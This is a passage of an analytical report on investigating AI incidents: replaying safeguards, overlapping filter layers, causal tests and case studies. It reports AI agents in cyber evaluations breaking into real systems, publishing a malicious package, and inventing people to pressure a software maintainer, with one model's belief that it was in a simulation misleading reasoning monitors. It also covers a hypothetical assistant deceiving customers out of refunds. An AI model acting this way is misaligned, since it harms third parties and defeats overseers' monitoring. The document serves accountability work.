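Developers may discard a grader or overwrite it with a newer version. The newer version is a poor substitute for the original, especially if the developer updated it because of the incident. If the old scores survive, investigators can train a replacement grader to predict them and test it on scores they held back. The replacement will be least reliable on replies unlike any in the records, which may include the harmful ones.

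The human choices used to train the grader can also help show whether the objective rewarded the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues show that the useful comparisons are between a reply that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. Counting how often agreement wins is not enough, because standard reward models learn from the logarithm of the odds that raters choose a reply. For example, across ten equally common pairs, raters might choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins most comparisons, but the tenth pair is lopsided enough to bring the average log-odds down to about −0.09, so the grader would slightly favour correction.

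When a model trains on several rewards at once, each can look harmless alone. The two teams found this when each added 0.2 to the approval weight, raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. Removing one change at a time can also mislead. If each team had added 0.4, removing either change alone would have left the weight at 0.8, and that change would have seemed not to be at fault. Scoring the replies with the full formula, at every combination of the suspected changes, avoids both mistakes and takes far less compute than retraining.

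Retraining a large model can cost too much for anyone but its developer, and the developer may be reluctant to fund a test that could produce evidence against it. A cheaper option is to restart from the last checkpoint before the behaviour appeared and repeat only the training that followed. Investigators can also retrain a smaller model, but it may never learn the behaviour that the larger one did, so a negative result is only weak evidence that the objective didn't reward it. Best-of-*N* selection, which uses the original grader to choose among the early model's replies, is cheaper still. It can show which of those replies the grader would have rewarded, but it will miss behaviour that first appeared during training.

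## Testing whether a safeguard failed

To find out why nothing stopped a harmful behaviour, investigators can replay the recorded events through each safeguard, first as it was at the time and then as its makers meant it to be.

### The replay test

The test has five steps:

1. List every safeguard that should have applied, using design documents, risk assessments and any agreement between developer and operator. Include the people who were supposed to review replies or respond to alerts.
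2. Establish the state of each safeguard at the time of the harm from the change history and logs.
3. Replay the recorded inputs through that version. If it blocks replies that customers actually received, the copy is wrong.
4. Replay the same inputs through the intended configuration, as documents from before the harm describe it.
5. Ask whether the safeguard, working as specified, would have prevented the harm.

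| State | What the records show | Replay through the intended configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody built it | There is nothing to run |
| Switched off | It existed but wasn't running | Blocks the harm |
| Misconfigured | It ran with the wrong settings | Blocks the harm |
| Defeated | It ran with the right settings, and someone disguised the request | Lets the disguised request through, but blocks the same request in plain form |
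| Working as built but inadequate | It ran with the right settings, and nobody disguised anything | Lets the harm through |

In the refund shop, a software update in April disabled the policy checker. Suppose investigators collect 200 replies, all sent after the update, in which the AI system wrongly talked customers out of refunds. They run these replies through the checker with its March settings, and it blocks 170. The disabled checker therefore explains how those 170 reached customers, but the other 30 would have got through anyway.

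Someone had switched the checker off, but this would have made no difference to these customers if the March version had blocked none of them. A finding should therefore give the safeguard's state and its effect separately.

Investigators should also replay some honest replies through the checker, because one that blocks everything would have prevented the harm but no shop could use it. If the March version also blocks 60 of 200 honest replies, the shop may have had a good reason to turn it off.

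Replaying fixed replies can exaggerate how much a safeguard would have helped, because an assistant whose draft is blocked may write another. The March checker misses 15% of harmful drafts. If the assistant makes up to three attempts in each harmful conversation, and the checker has the same independent chance of missing each one, a harmful reply gets through in 39% of those conversations. Investigators can account for this by rerunning the assistant in a copy of the system with the checker on and letting the assistant respond to each block.

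An alert from a monitor prevents no harm until somebody acts on it. Investigators therefore also have to use the replay to find out when the alert would have arrived, and estimate how long staff would have taken to respond.

### When several layers miss the same cases

Suppose a system has three safeguards, which miss 10%, 5% and 20% of harmful cases. If the misses are independent, 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.1%, of harmful cases get past all three. But the safeguards may miss the same cases. If the first misses everything the second misses, it adds no protection, and 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, get through, assuming the third's misses are still independent.

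| How the misses overlap | Harmful cases that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All three layers miss independently | 10 |
| The first layer misses everything the second misses, and the third is independent | 100 |
| The first and third layers both miss everything the second misses | 500 |

Layers can overlap in this way if their makers trained them on the same examples, or if none of them handles Spanish well. A developer who tests each layer separately and multiplies the results would expect 10 failures but might get 500.

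Overlap also affects which safeguard is to blame. Suppose someone had switched off the first layer before the harm. If the layers' misses were independent, the share getting through would have risen from 0.1% to 1%, so the missing layer would account for nine in ten of the harmful cases. If the misses overlap, as in the second row, 1% gets through whether the first layer is on or off, so its absence would account for none of them.

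The overlap can be hard to see in production logs, because the second layer usually receives only the cases that the first has let through. In the second row of the table, the second layer misses 5% of all harmful cases but half of those that reach it. Investigators should therefore run every case through every layer, including cases an earlier layer would have stopped.

### Protections that weaken in long conversations

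ChatGPT had several layers of protection for users who mentioned suicide. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond supportively. The models were also meant to direct people to crisis lines. Classifiers, separate programs that score text for danger, blocked replies that broke these rules.

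OpenAI acknowledged two weaknesses. Safety training could become less effective during long conversations, so ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. Classifiers also sometimes rated content as less severe than it was and failed to block it. The company did not say how often either problem occurred, or whether both tended to occur in the same conversations. If they did, the classifiers would have given less protection when the safety training was also less effective.

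To tell whether a safeguard weakens over a long conversation, investigators need to compare the failure rate *per reply* at different points. Long conversations can have a high failure rate even if the safeguard works equally well throughout, because each reply is another chance to fail. If every reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 100 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one harmful reply.

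Investigators can test whether the earlier conversation weakened a safeguard by cutting a recorded conversation at several places, adding the same high-risk message after each cut, and sampling many replies. The matched control is a new chat containing only that message. Replacing the earlier messages with unrelated talk of the same length would help separate the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of its content.

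Investigators should replay the dangerous message through the classifier separately. If the score is high but still below the blocking threshold, lowering the threshold might be enough. If the score is low, the classifier itself is inadequate.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI later reported that the share of suicide-related responses meeting its standards had risen from 77% to 91% in its own tests. It also put the updated model's reliability in longer conversations above 95%, again based on its own tests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further changes to help the model notice risk that emerges gradually, so the company evidently still saw room for improvement.

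### Evaluations with safeguards switched off

Developers and testers often switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which another protection then failed. The Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

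The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a simulated network to find a piece of secret data. According to their prompt, they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. Anthropic's account is detailed enough to assign a state to each safeguard.

| Safeguard | State during the six runs |
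|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Misconfigured |
| Classifiers and monitoring used with public models | Switched off on purpose |
| Limits in the prompt on where to look for the data | Absent |
| Live monitoring of the evaluation | Absent |
| Safety training | Present, but only one of the three models stopped when it recognised a real target |

Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models "would have blocked the behaviors identified". This is plausible, but its account includes no replay results to support it. A replay should show the step at which the classifiers would have intervened. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Blocking the upload would have prevented that harm, but an alert two hours later would have come too late. The classifiers might also have stopped the exercise at its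 first simulated attack. In that case, Anthropic's claim would be true but would not be evidence that the classifiers could recognise a real target.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had false information about their surroundings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* is more critical, saying that a model kept pursuing its goal after noting in its reasoning that there was a problem.

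The transcripts give some support to both. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but never stopped because of it. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. The open connection made all three break-ins possible, but it can't explain why the models responded differently. The models' scenarios also differed, so a fair comparison would run all three in the same scenario, with safe copies of the targets.

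The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own tests that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

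AISI had intended most of the configuration, including allowing internet access and switching off the developers' classifiers, so replaying the runs through the intended configuration would let the same actions through. The mistake was the decision to use that configuration. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

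AISI's monitoring was also inadequate. It had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, but a general security monitor didn't flag unusual traffic until 28 July. Staff then stopped the runs within about an hour.

The missing safeguards explain how the agents could reach real people, but not why they tried to deceive them. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none. The whole evaluation ran with internet access and disabled classifiers, so something else must explain the difference between models. Some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, which may have pushed them towards extreme methods, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The counts should be treated with caution because the runs were not independent,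 as some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

### The automatic brakes in the 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), examines several layers of protection.

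Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her previous movements, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then waited one second and, because it could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, planned a gradual slowdown. Uber relied on the human operator to brake hard in such cases, but the operator was looking at her phone.

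The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake module had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated what its brakes would have done, varying the pedestrian's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the real crash, it was travelling at 39 mph just before impact.

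The simulation is good evidence that the lack of automatic braking mattered, but probably optimistic. It assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The NTSB reports that Volvo's system protected pedestrians at up to 43 mph and could cut the car's speed by up to 28 mph. The car was going slightly faster than 43 mph when the system would have activated, so slowing it to below 10 mph would have meant cutting its speed by more than 33 mph.

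The NTSB found that disabling Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. But it gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It did not list the disabled system separately. An investigator can therefore establish that a safeguard was off, and that it would probably have helped, without treating its being off as the main cause.

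The layers also depended on each other. Uber left out hard braking because it counted on the operator, and people tend to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Multiplying the software's failure rate by an alert driver's failure rate would have underestimated the risk.

### Hindsight and self-run replays

According to Fortune (2019), Uber later revised its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The claim is some evidence that the repair works, but little evidence of what Uber should have built beforehand, because its engineers knew by then exactly how the crash had happened. Testing the software on other people crossing outside crosswalks, in recordings the engineers hadn't used, would be more convincing.

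After an accident, almost any missing control looks obvious. Investigators can reduce this bias by finding out what people knew and did before the harm. Fortune notes that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two safety drivers per car. Uber had done the same until autumn 2017, when it combined the two jobs. AISI says it already uses detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. People could have thought of either control without hindsight. By contrast, AISI says it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed an explicit instruction not to manipulate people. Investigators can also give the original design documents to engineers who don't know what happened and ask them which controls they would add.

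Developers usually run the replays themselves, since they have the model and the old settings. Volvo simulated its own brakes, and OpenAI ran its own replays with production safeguards after the Hugging Face intrusion. The results may well be accurate, but a developer can choose which cases to replay and which settings to call "intended". Outside reviewers should make both choices and see every result. Anthropic and AISI said they planned to have METR review their incidents.

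### The dispute over Grok's sexualised images

Investigators can test whether a safeguard failed only if there was one. The companies behind Grok and their critics disagree about whether Grok had one. According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, xAI made Grok's image generation and editing tools available to all users in December 2025. People soon used them to create sexualised pictures of real women and children without consent.

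OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports about 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January, including 23,000 that probably depicted minors. That would average more than 10,000 images an hour. Canada's privacy commissioner, quoted in Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, cited researchers who had measured well over 6,000 an hour at one point. The exact total is uncertain, but both rates are far too high to be explained by a handful of isolated lapses.

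The first claims that safeguards had failed came from Grok, and its posts are poor evidence of what xAI thought had gone wrong. The chatbot's apology for "a failure in safeguards" circulated widely, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that a user had prompted Grok to write it and that xAI had said nothing. Another Grok post mentioned "isolated cases" and said that xAI was improving its safeguards. xAI's own reply to the press was "Legacy Media Lies", according to CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors*.

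The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave an account in November 2026 in which Grok had safeguards and users defeated them. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) quotes its statement that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without consent have no place in Grok. The company said it acts against users who try to break its safeguards and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". It has also sued several users.

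Critics say Grok was built to allow sexualised images. In January, a group of American attorneys general wrote that the ability to create them "appears to be a feature, not a bug", according to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. Virginia points to the marketing of a "spicy mode" and to published system prompts that told Grok to assume good intent and placed few restrictions on sexual content. It also claims that most major developers prevented their products from making sexualised images.

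If Virginia is right about the marketing, the marketing is good evidence that xAI wanted Grok to produce nudity. It is weaker evidence that xAI wanted nude images of real people who hadn't consented, because a company could want nudity without wanting that. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* quotes a company filing that lists "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" among the risks of its permissive modes. The filing would be evidence that the company knew of the risk at launch only if the company had already recognised it by December.

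Virginia also alleges that the company "stripped out" standard safeguards and that it "declined to implement" them. Removing a safeguard leaves a record of the change, and someone usually approved it. If nobody built the safeguard, investigators would look for a proposal that managers turned down. No court has ruled on these allegations.

A Dutch court has ruled on the narrower question of whether later safeguards worked. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that xAI claimed to have had stringent safeguards in place since 20 January. On 9 March, the companies categorically denied in writing that Grok could still generate such content. The same day, the Dutch organisation Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video of a real person. One success refutes a claim of impossibility, but it does not show how often the safeguards failed.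 The court also noted that xAI argued both that generating child abuse material was now impossible and that nobody could guarantee this completely.

On 26 March, the court ordered xAI to stop generating such nonconsensual images of people living in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 a day. It rejected the argument that only users were liable, reasoning that xAI controls what Grok can do.

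The clearest finding about the launch came from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), which announced on 11 June that the companies had released the tool "without proper safeguards or sufficient consideration of potential privacy harms" and had broken privacy law. This contradicts the idea that users merely found ways round adequate protections. However, failing to consider the harm is closer to negligence than to design.

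The commissioner welcomed the safeguards the companies had added since January, and the companies promised him quarterly reports and independent audits. He also recommended that they suspend the tool until all the appropriate safeguards were in place, but they refused, and he has no power to order a suspension. By then the companies knew what the tool had done, so their refusal is better evidence of a knowing choice than anything published about the launch.

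The answer may differ for images of adults and of children. A replay would need the December version of Grok, the recorded requests, and xAI's written rules from before the launch. If those rules allowed users to undress real adults in photographs, Grok did what xAI had specified. If they prohibited sexualised images of children and Grok produced them anyway, a safeguard was absent, misconfigured, defeated or inadequate, and the replay could help show which.

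## Combining the evidence into a finding

An investigation of the refund shop might find a grader that favours bad replies, a manager who knew about those replies and a checker that was switched off. The finding should list every contributing cause, because any one of them could be mistaken for the whole explanation. For each cause, it should give the evidence, the investigator's confidence and the observation that would rule that cause out.

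For the version of the shop in which all three explanations are true, the finding could look like this, with some assumed results:

| Contributing cause | Evidence | Confidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward for closing tickets taught the assistant to discourage refunds | The grader scores such replies above honest ones. The behaviour rose from 2% to 40% of conversations during reinforcement learning, and a copy trained without the reward shows it in 4% | 95% | Further pairs of retrained copies that behave alike |
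| From March, the manager kept the grader although he knew of the harm | His reply to a summary of the complaints: "Leave it until summer" | 90% | Logs showing that someone else used his account |
| From April, the missing checker let more of the replies reach customers | With its March settings, the checker blocks 170 of 200 harmful replies | 90%, for those 170 | Reruns in which the assistant rewrites blocked replies until nearly all pass |

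The percentages don't have to add up to 100, because all three causes can be real.

The last column guards against findings that are too vague to overturn. "The assistant was badly aligned" would be hard to overturn, because almost any bad behaviour fits it. Investigators should also list the explanations they tested and found no evidence for and, separately, those they could not test. If the developer has deleted its checkpoints, "we found no evidence that training caused this" is true but misleading, because the investigators had no checkpoints to test.

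### When removing a cause changes nothing

Investigators usually test a suspected cause by checking whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own, as when the assistant was instructed to discourage refunds and also learned to do so in training. Suppose an investigator tests the assistant with and without each cause, in all four combinations, and measures how often it wrongly talks customers out of refunds.

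| | Trained to close tickets | Trained without that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 41% | 38% |
| No instruction | 40% | 2% |

Deleting the instruction lowers the rate by one percentage point and removing the reward lowers it by three, but removing both eliminates nearly all the harm.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss the same problem with two fires advancing on a house. If fire A burns the house down first, most people call A the cause, even if fire B would certainly have destroyed it later. Their solution is to apply the but-for test under changed circumstances. A factor is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

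- The factor and the harm both occurred.
- Under some setting of the other factors, removing this one removes the harm. With this factor in place, the harm must still occur whichever of those other changes the investigator makes, even with intermediate steps held at their actual values.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise "dropping a match and sneezing" would count as the cause of a forest fire.

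In the shop, simplified so that each factor is either 1 (present) or 0 (absent), the rule is

*harm = max(instruction, training)*

The instruction and training are both 1, so changing only the instruction to 0 leaves the harm at 1. If the investigator first sets training to 0, the harm depends entirely on the instruction, so the instruction is a cause. The same argument shows that training is also a cause.

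*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a stricter rule. Investigators may hold other factors fixed only at the values they actually had, so they can't suppose the training was absent when they test the instruction. Under this rule, the instruction and the training together are the cause, and each is only part of it. This version has a practical advantage because it distinguishes this shop from one where the assistant misbehaves only if both factors are present. In that second shop, each factor is a full cause and removing either one is a sufficient repair, whereas in the first shop the repair has to remove both.

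Sometimes one fault takes effect before another can. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, and a faulty script would have cancelled the claim that night if the customer had managed to file it. The but-for test would clear the assistant, because without the refusal the script would still have stopped the refund. But investigators can see from the logs that the refusal blocked the claim, so the script cancelled nothing. If they hold that fact fixed and remove the refusal, the customer gets the refund, so the refusal is the cause. Removing the script makes no difference, whichever facts they hold fixed.

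Halpern and Pearl stress that causal claims of this kind hold only relative to a model of the situation. An investigator whose model omits the checker can't find that the checker's absence was a cause. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as an advantage, because it focuses the argument on which model better represents the events.

The definition of a cause is still disputed. Halpern accepts that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a rival approach in which a cause is a necessary member of a set of factors that are sufficient together. Investigators can avoid much of this dispute by publishing the rates for all four combinations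 and stating that either cause would have been enough on its own.

### What a missing instruction is worth

Investigators who suspect design often have to reason from missing evidence. Suppose nobody has found the manager's reply about the complaints. Before searching the old system prompts, an investigator puts the odds that the shop designed the behaviour at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

The search should change those odds according to its likelihood ratio:

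*likelihood ratio = Pr[finding | design] / Pr[finding | no design]*

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

We assume that a shop that designed the behaviour would write it into the prompt two times in three and otherwise give the order some other way. We also assume that a shop that didn't design it would never have such an instruction. With a complete archive of prompts, the probability of finding no instruction is then 1/3 if the shop designed the behaviour and 1 if it didn't. This likelihood ratio of 1/3 lowers the odds of design to 1 to 12, a probability of about 8%.

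Now suppose the archive is patchy and has only a one-in-four chance of containing the relevant version. If the behaviour was designed, the search would find an instruction in one case in six (2/3 × 1/4) and miss it in the other five. The likelihood ratio is 5/6, or 1/1.2, so the new odds of design are 1 to 4.8 and its probability is still about 17%.

Both investigators could write "we found no instruction", but the sentence is much stronger evidence from the first. A finding should therefore describe how complete the archive was and report the likelihood ratio separately from the starting odds, which are largely a matter of judgement. A reader who started with a 50% probability of design would lower it to 25% after learning that the complete archive contained no instruction.

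### Evidence that shares a source

Suppose the investigator with the complete archive then searches the staff messages and finds no discussion of discouraging refunds. If half the shops that design such behaviour leave no messages about it, while innocent shops never have any, this finding has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. Multiplying everything together gives odds of 1 to 24 that the behaviour was designed, or a probability of 4%.

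That may be a mistake, because one fact could explain both silences. A manager who gives the order in a meeting leaves nothing in the prompt and nothing in the messages. If every shop that keeps the order out of its prompt also keeps it out of its messages, the second search adds no information and the probability stays at 8%. The correct multiplier is the likelihood ratio of the second finding *given the first*:

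*Pr[no messages | design, no instruction] / Pr[no messages | no design, no instruction]*

Under these assumptions it is 1.

Dependent evidence can also mislead a real investigation. Mythos 5, the Claude model that published a malicious software package during a test, repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic reports trying out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. An investigator who treated the reasoning and the monitors' verdict as two separate signs of an innocent mistake would be counting the same evidence twice.

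### Which results discriminate

A result helps distinguish between explanations only if it is more likely under some than others. The table shows how common results bear on the refund case.

| Result | Design | Flawed objective | Failed safeguard | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of similar complaints | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| The assistant apologises and calls its refusal a mistake | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
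| The company calls the behaviour an error | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| A new filter stops the harm | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| A complete prompt archive contains no instruction | Less likely | Little change | Little change | Yes |
| A manager accepted the known harm in writing | Much more likely | Little change | Little change | Yes |
| The behaviour persists without the shop's prompt | Less likely for the shop, open for the developer | More likely | Little change | Yes |
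| The original grader prefers the harmful replies | Little change | More likely | Little change | Yes |
| The restored checker blocks most of the harmful replies | Little change | Little change | More likely | Yes |

The results in the first four rows are usually the easiest to get, so early accounts of an incident tend to rely on them. "Little change" appears often in the other rows because evidence for one explanation seldom counts against another; a bad grader, for example, doesn't make it less likely that the checker was off.

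Some results show that the model itself contributed to the harmful behaviour but don't identify what went wrong in training. AISI saw Mythos 5 try to get malicious code into a public software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Something about Mythos 5 therefore contributed, but a flawed reward, a wrong goal learned from a sound reward, or imitation of bad examples could each explain the gap. The other models were also continuing a transcript that Mythos 5 had written, which may have affected their rates.

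### What a successful repair shows

If a filter stops the harm, people may conclude that a failed filter caused it. Two equations show the mistake:

*draft = max(instruction, training)*

*harm = draft × (1 − filter)*

The filter appears only in the second equation, so switching it on changes whether a bad reply reaches the customer, but not whether the assistant drafts one. If the filter works, this shows that the harm passed through a point where something could have blocked it. Its success doesn't show where the behaviour came from, because the filter would work equally well whether the manager ordered the behaviour, training rewarded it or the assistant copied it from old conversations. It also doesn't show that an earlier filter failed, since there may never have been one.

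The filter may even have had nothing to block. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee after the assassin has decided not to poison it. The person survives, but most people would deny that the antidote was the reason. Similarly, the developer might release a new model on the morning of the day the shop installs its filter, and the new model might be what stops the complaints. If the filter's log contains no blocked replies, the filter did not end the complaints.

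Investigators can also make the opposite error and list too many missing safeguards as causes. Under the but-for test, the absence of any filter that would have prevented the harm is a cause, even if nobody had thought of that filter. Investigators can limit the list to safeguards that the makers had promised, that a rule required or that similar companies normally used.

Repairs to training are harder to interpret because a new model usually differs from the old one in many ways. Anthropic built a simulated version of the task in which Mythos 5 had published the package. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training are responsible. Its best evidence is a more controlled comparison, in which adding training tasks aimed at alignment reduced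 biased reasoning on a held-out test.

But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their lower rate may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet. The same doubt arose over the attack AISI observed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the test.

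Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Examples appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic takes this as evidence that its training tasks don't directly reward the habit, though it may still have grown out of some other behaviour that training did reward.

Investigators can test a repair by undoing it in a copy of the system and changing nothing else. If the harmful behaviour returns, and stops again when they restore the repair, coincidence is a poor explanation.

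### Who investigates

A developer has a stake in how people label its failures, because "misalignment" suggests a fault in the product it sells, while "operational failure" suggests a fault in a test network, which engineers can fix in a day.

Anthropic's view of its own incidents changed between July and September 2026. At first it described the break-ins as closer to operational failures and thought the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The earlier account relied on the models' chains of thought.

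The new assessment rests on better tests. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5's actions hardly changed, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Fresh copies of the model that saw each tool output without the preceding conversation were much more likely to think it came from a real system. By contrast, added clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 far less likely to proceed. Reruns also weakened the most reassuring part of the July account, that the research model had stopped on recognising a real target. When Anthropic resampled that run, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

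Anthropic also provided the safeguard tests missing from its July account. The classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July, and the classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two.

The revision counts in Anthropic's favour, because the new label is less flattering. But the company chose which tests to run and which results to publish, and a developer benefits if the worst behaviour came from a model it has already improved on. Anthropic's first search also missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth incident from January. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

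Outsiders may not learn that there is something to investigate. Anthropic reported in July that the two victims it had reached had not detected the intrusions. Company filings fill few of these gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms such as damage to elections or public information. Only 1% of incidents led a company to add details of the incident to its filing.

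Independent reviewers can obtain much more, but on terms the company accepts. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for example, describes access to the most capable internal models at four companies, and a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks to test the company's monitoring. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, although companies give it access and computing credit.

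METR has used this position to disagree in public, judging in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). This is evidence of independence, but readers can't see any reviews that a company has blocked. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it made no redactions. A later agreement was better because, although Anthropic could redact non-public information, METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether the missing material mattered to its findings (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

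Two investigators with different interests can partly check each other's findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside a separate report by AISI. Anthropic had trained the model, Mythos 5, and AISI had connected it to the internet, so each had a reason to stress the other's role in the incident. Both still found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. Their agreement is useful, but it counts for less than agreement between two independent investigations would, because they studied the same runs.

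### An accident board for AI

Some people want a permanent public body instead. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash. The NTSB can compel evidence but can't punish anyone. Manufacturers contribute technical staff to its inquiries, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be frank.

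Public databases have recorded more than 9,000 AI incidents since 2016, but a board would not have to investigate them all, just as the NTSB investigates only a small selection of road crashes. A more serious problem is that AI systems have no equivalent of a flight recorder, so a board with full legal powers might still find that the logs had expired. Qualified investigators are also scarce, and many work for the companies concerned or depend on them for access. Keeping reports out of court would deprive injured people of useful evidence, unless they could still obtain the underlying records.

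The US government created a similar board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022, but gave it no power to compel evidence and dismissed its members in January 2025. An AI board would need both legal powers and protection from dismissal to improve much on voluntary reviews. It would also depend on rules that make companies keep logs, graders and checkpoints.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic's agents

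METR agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, separately from its inquiry with Redwood Research at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* dates the announcement to 9 September 2026. METR will receive transcripts from outside the period of the incidents as well, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

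The eight weeks from the announcement ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by the end of that month. Its other work on Anthropic does not contain those findings. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. METR's publications of 5 November concern how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that they are separate from the break-in inquiry. For now, the finding that these four incidents involved misalignment rests on Anthropic's own assessment.

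### What the law requires

Most current laws ask for prompt notice of a serious incident, and few ask for an account of its causes.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Causal analysis | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault | High-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
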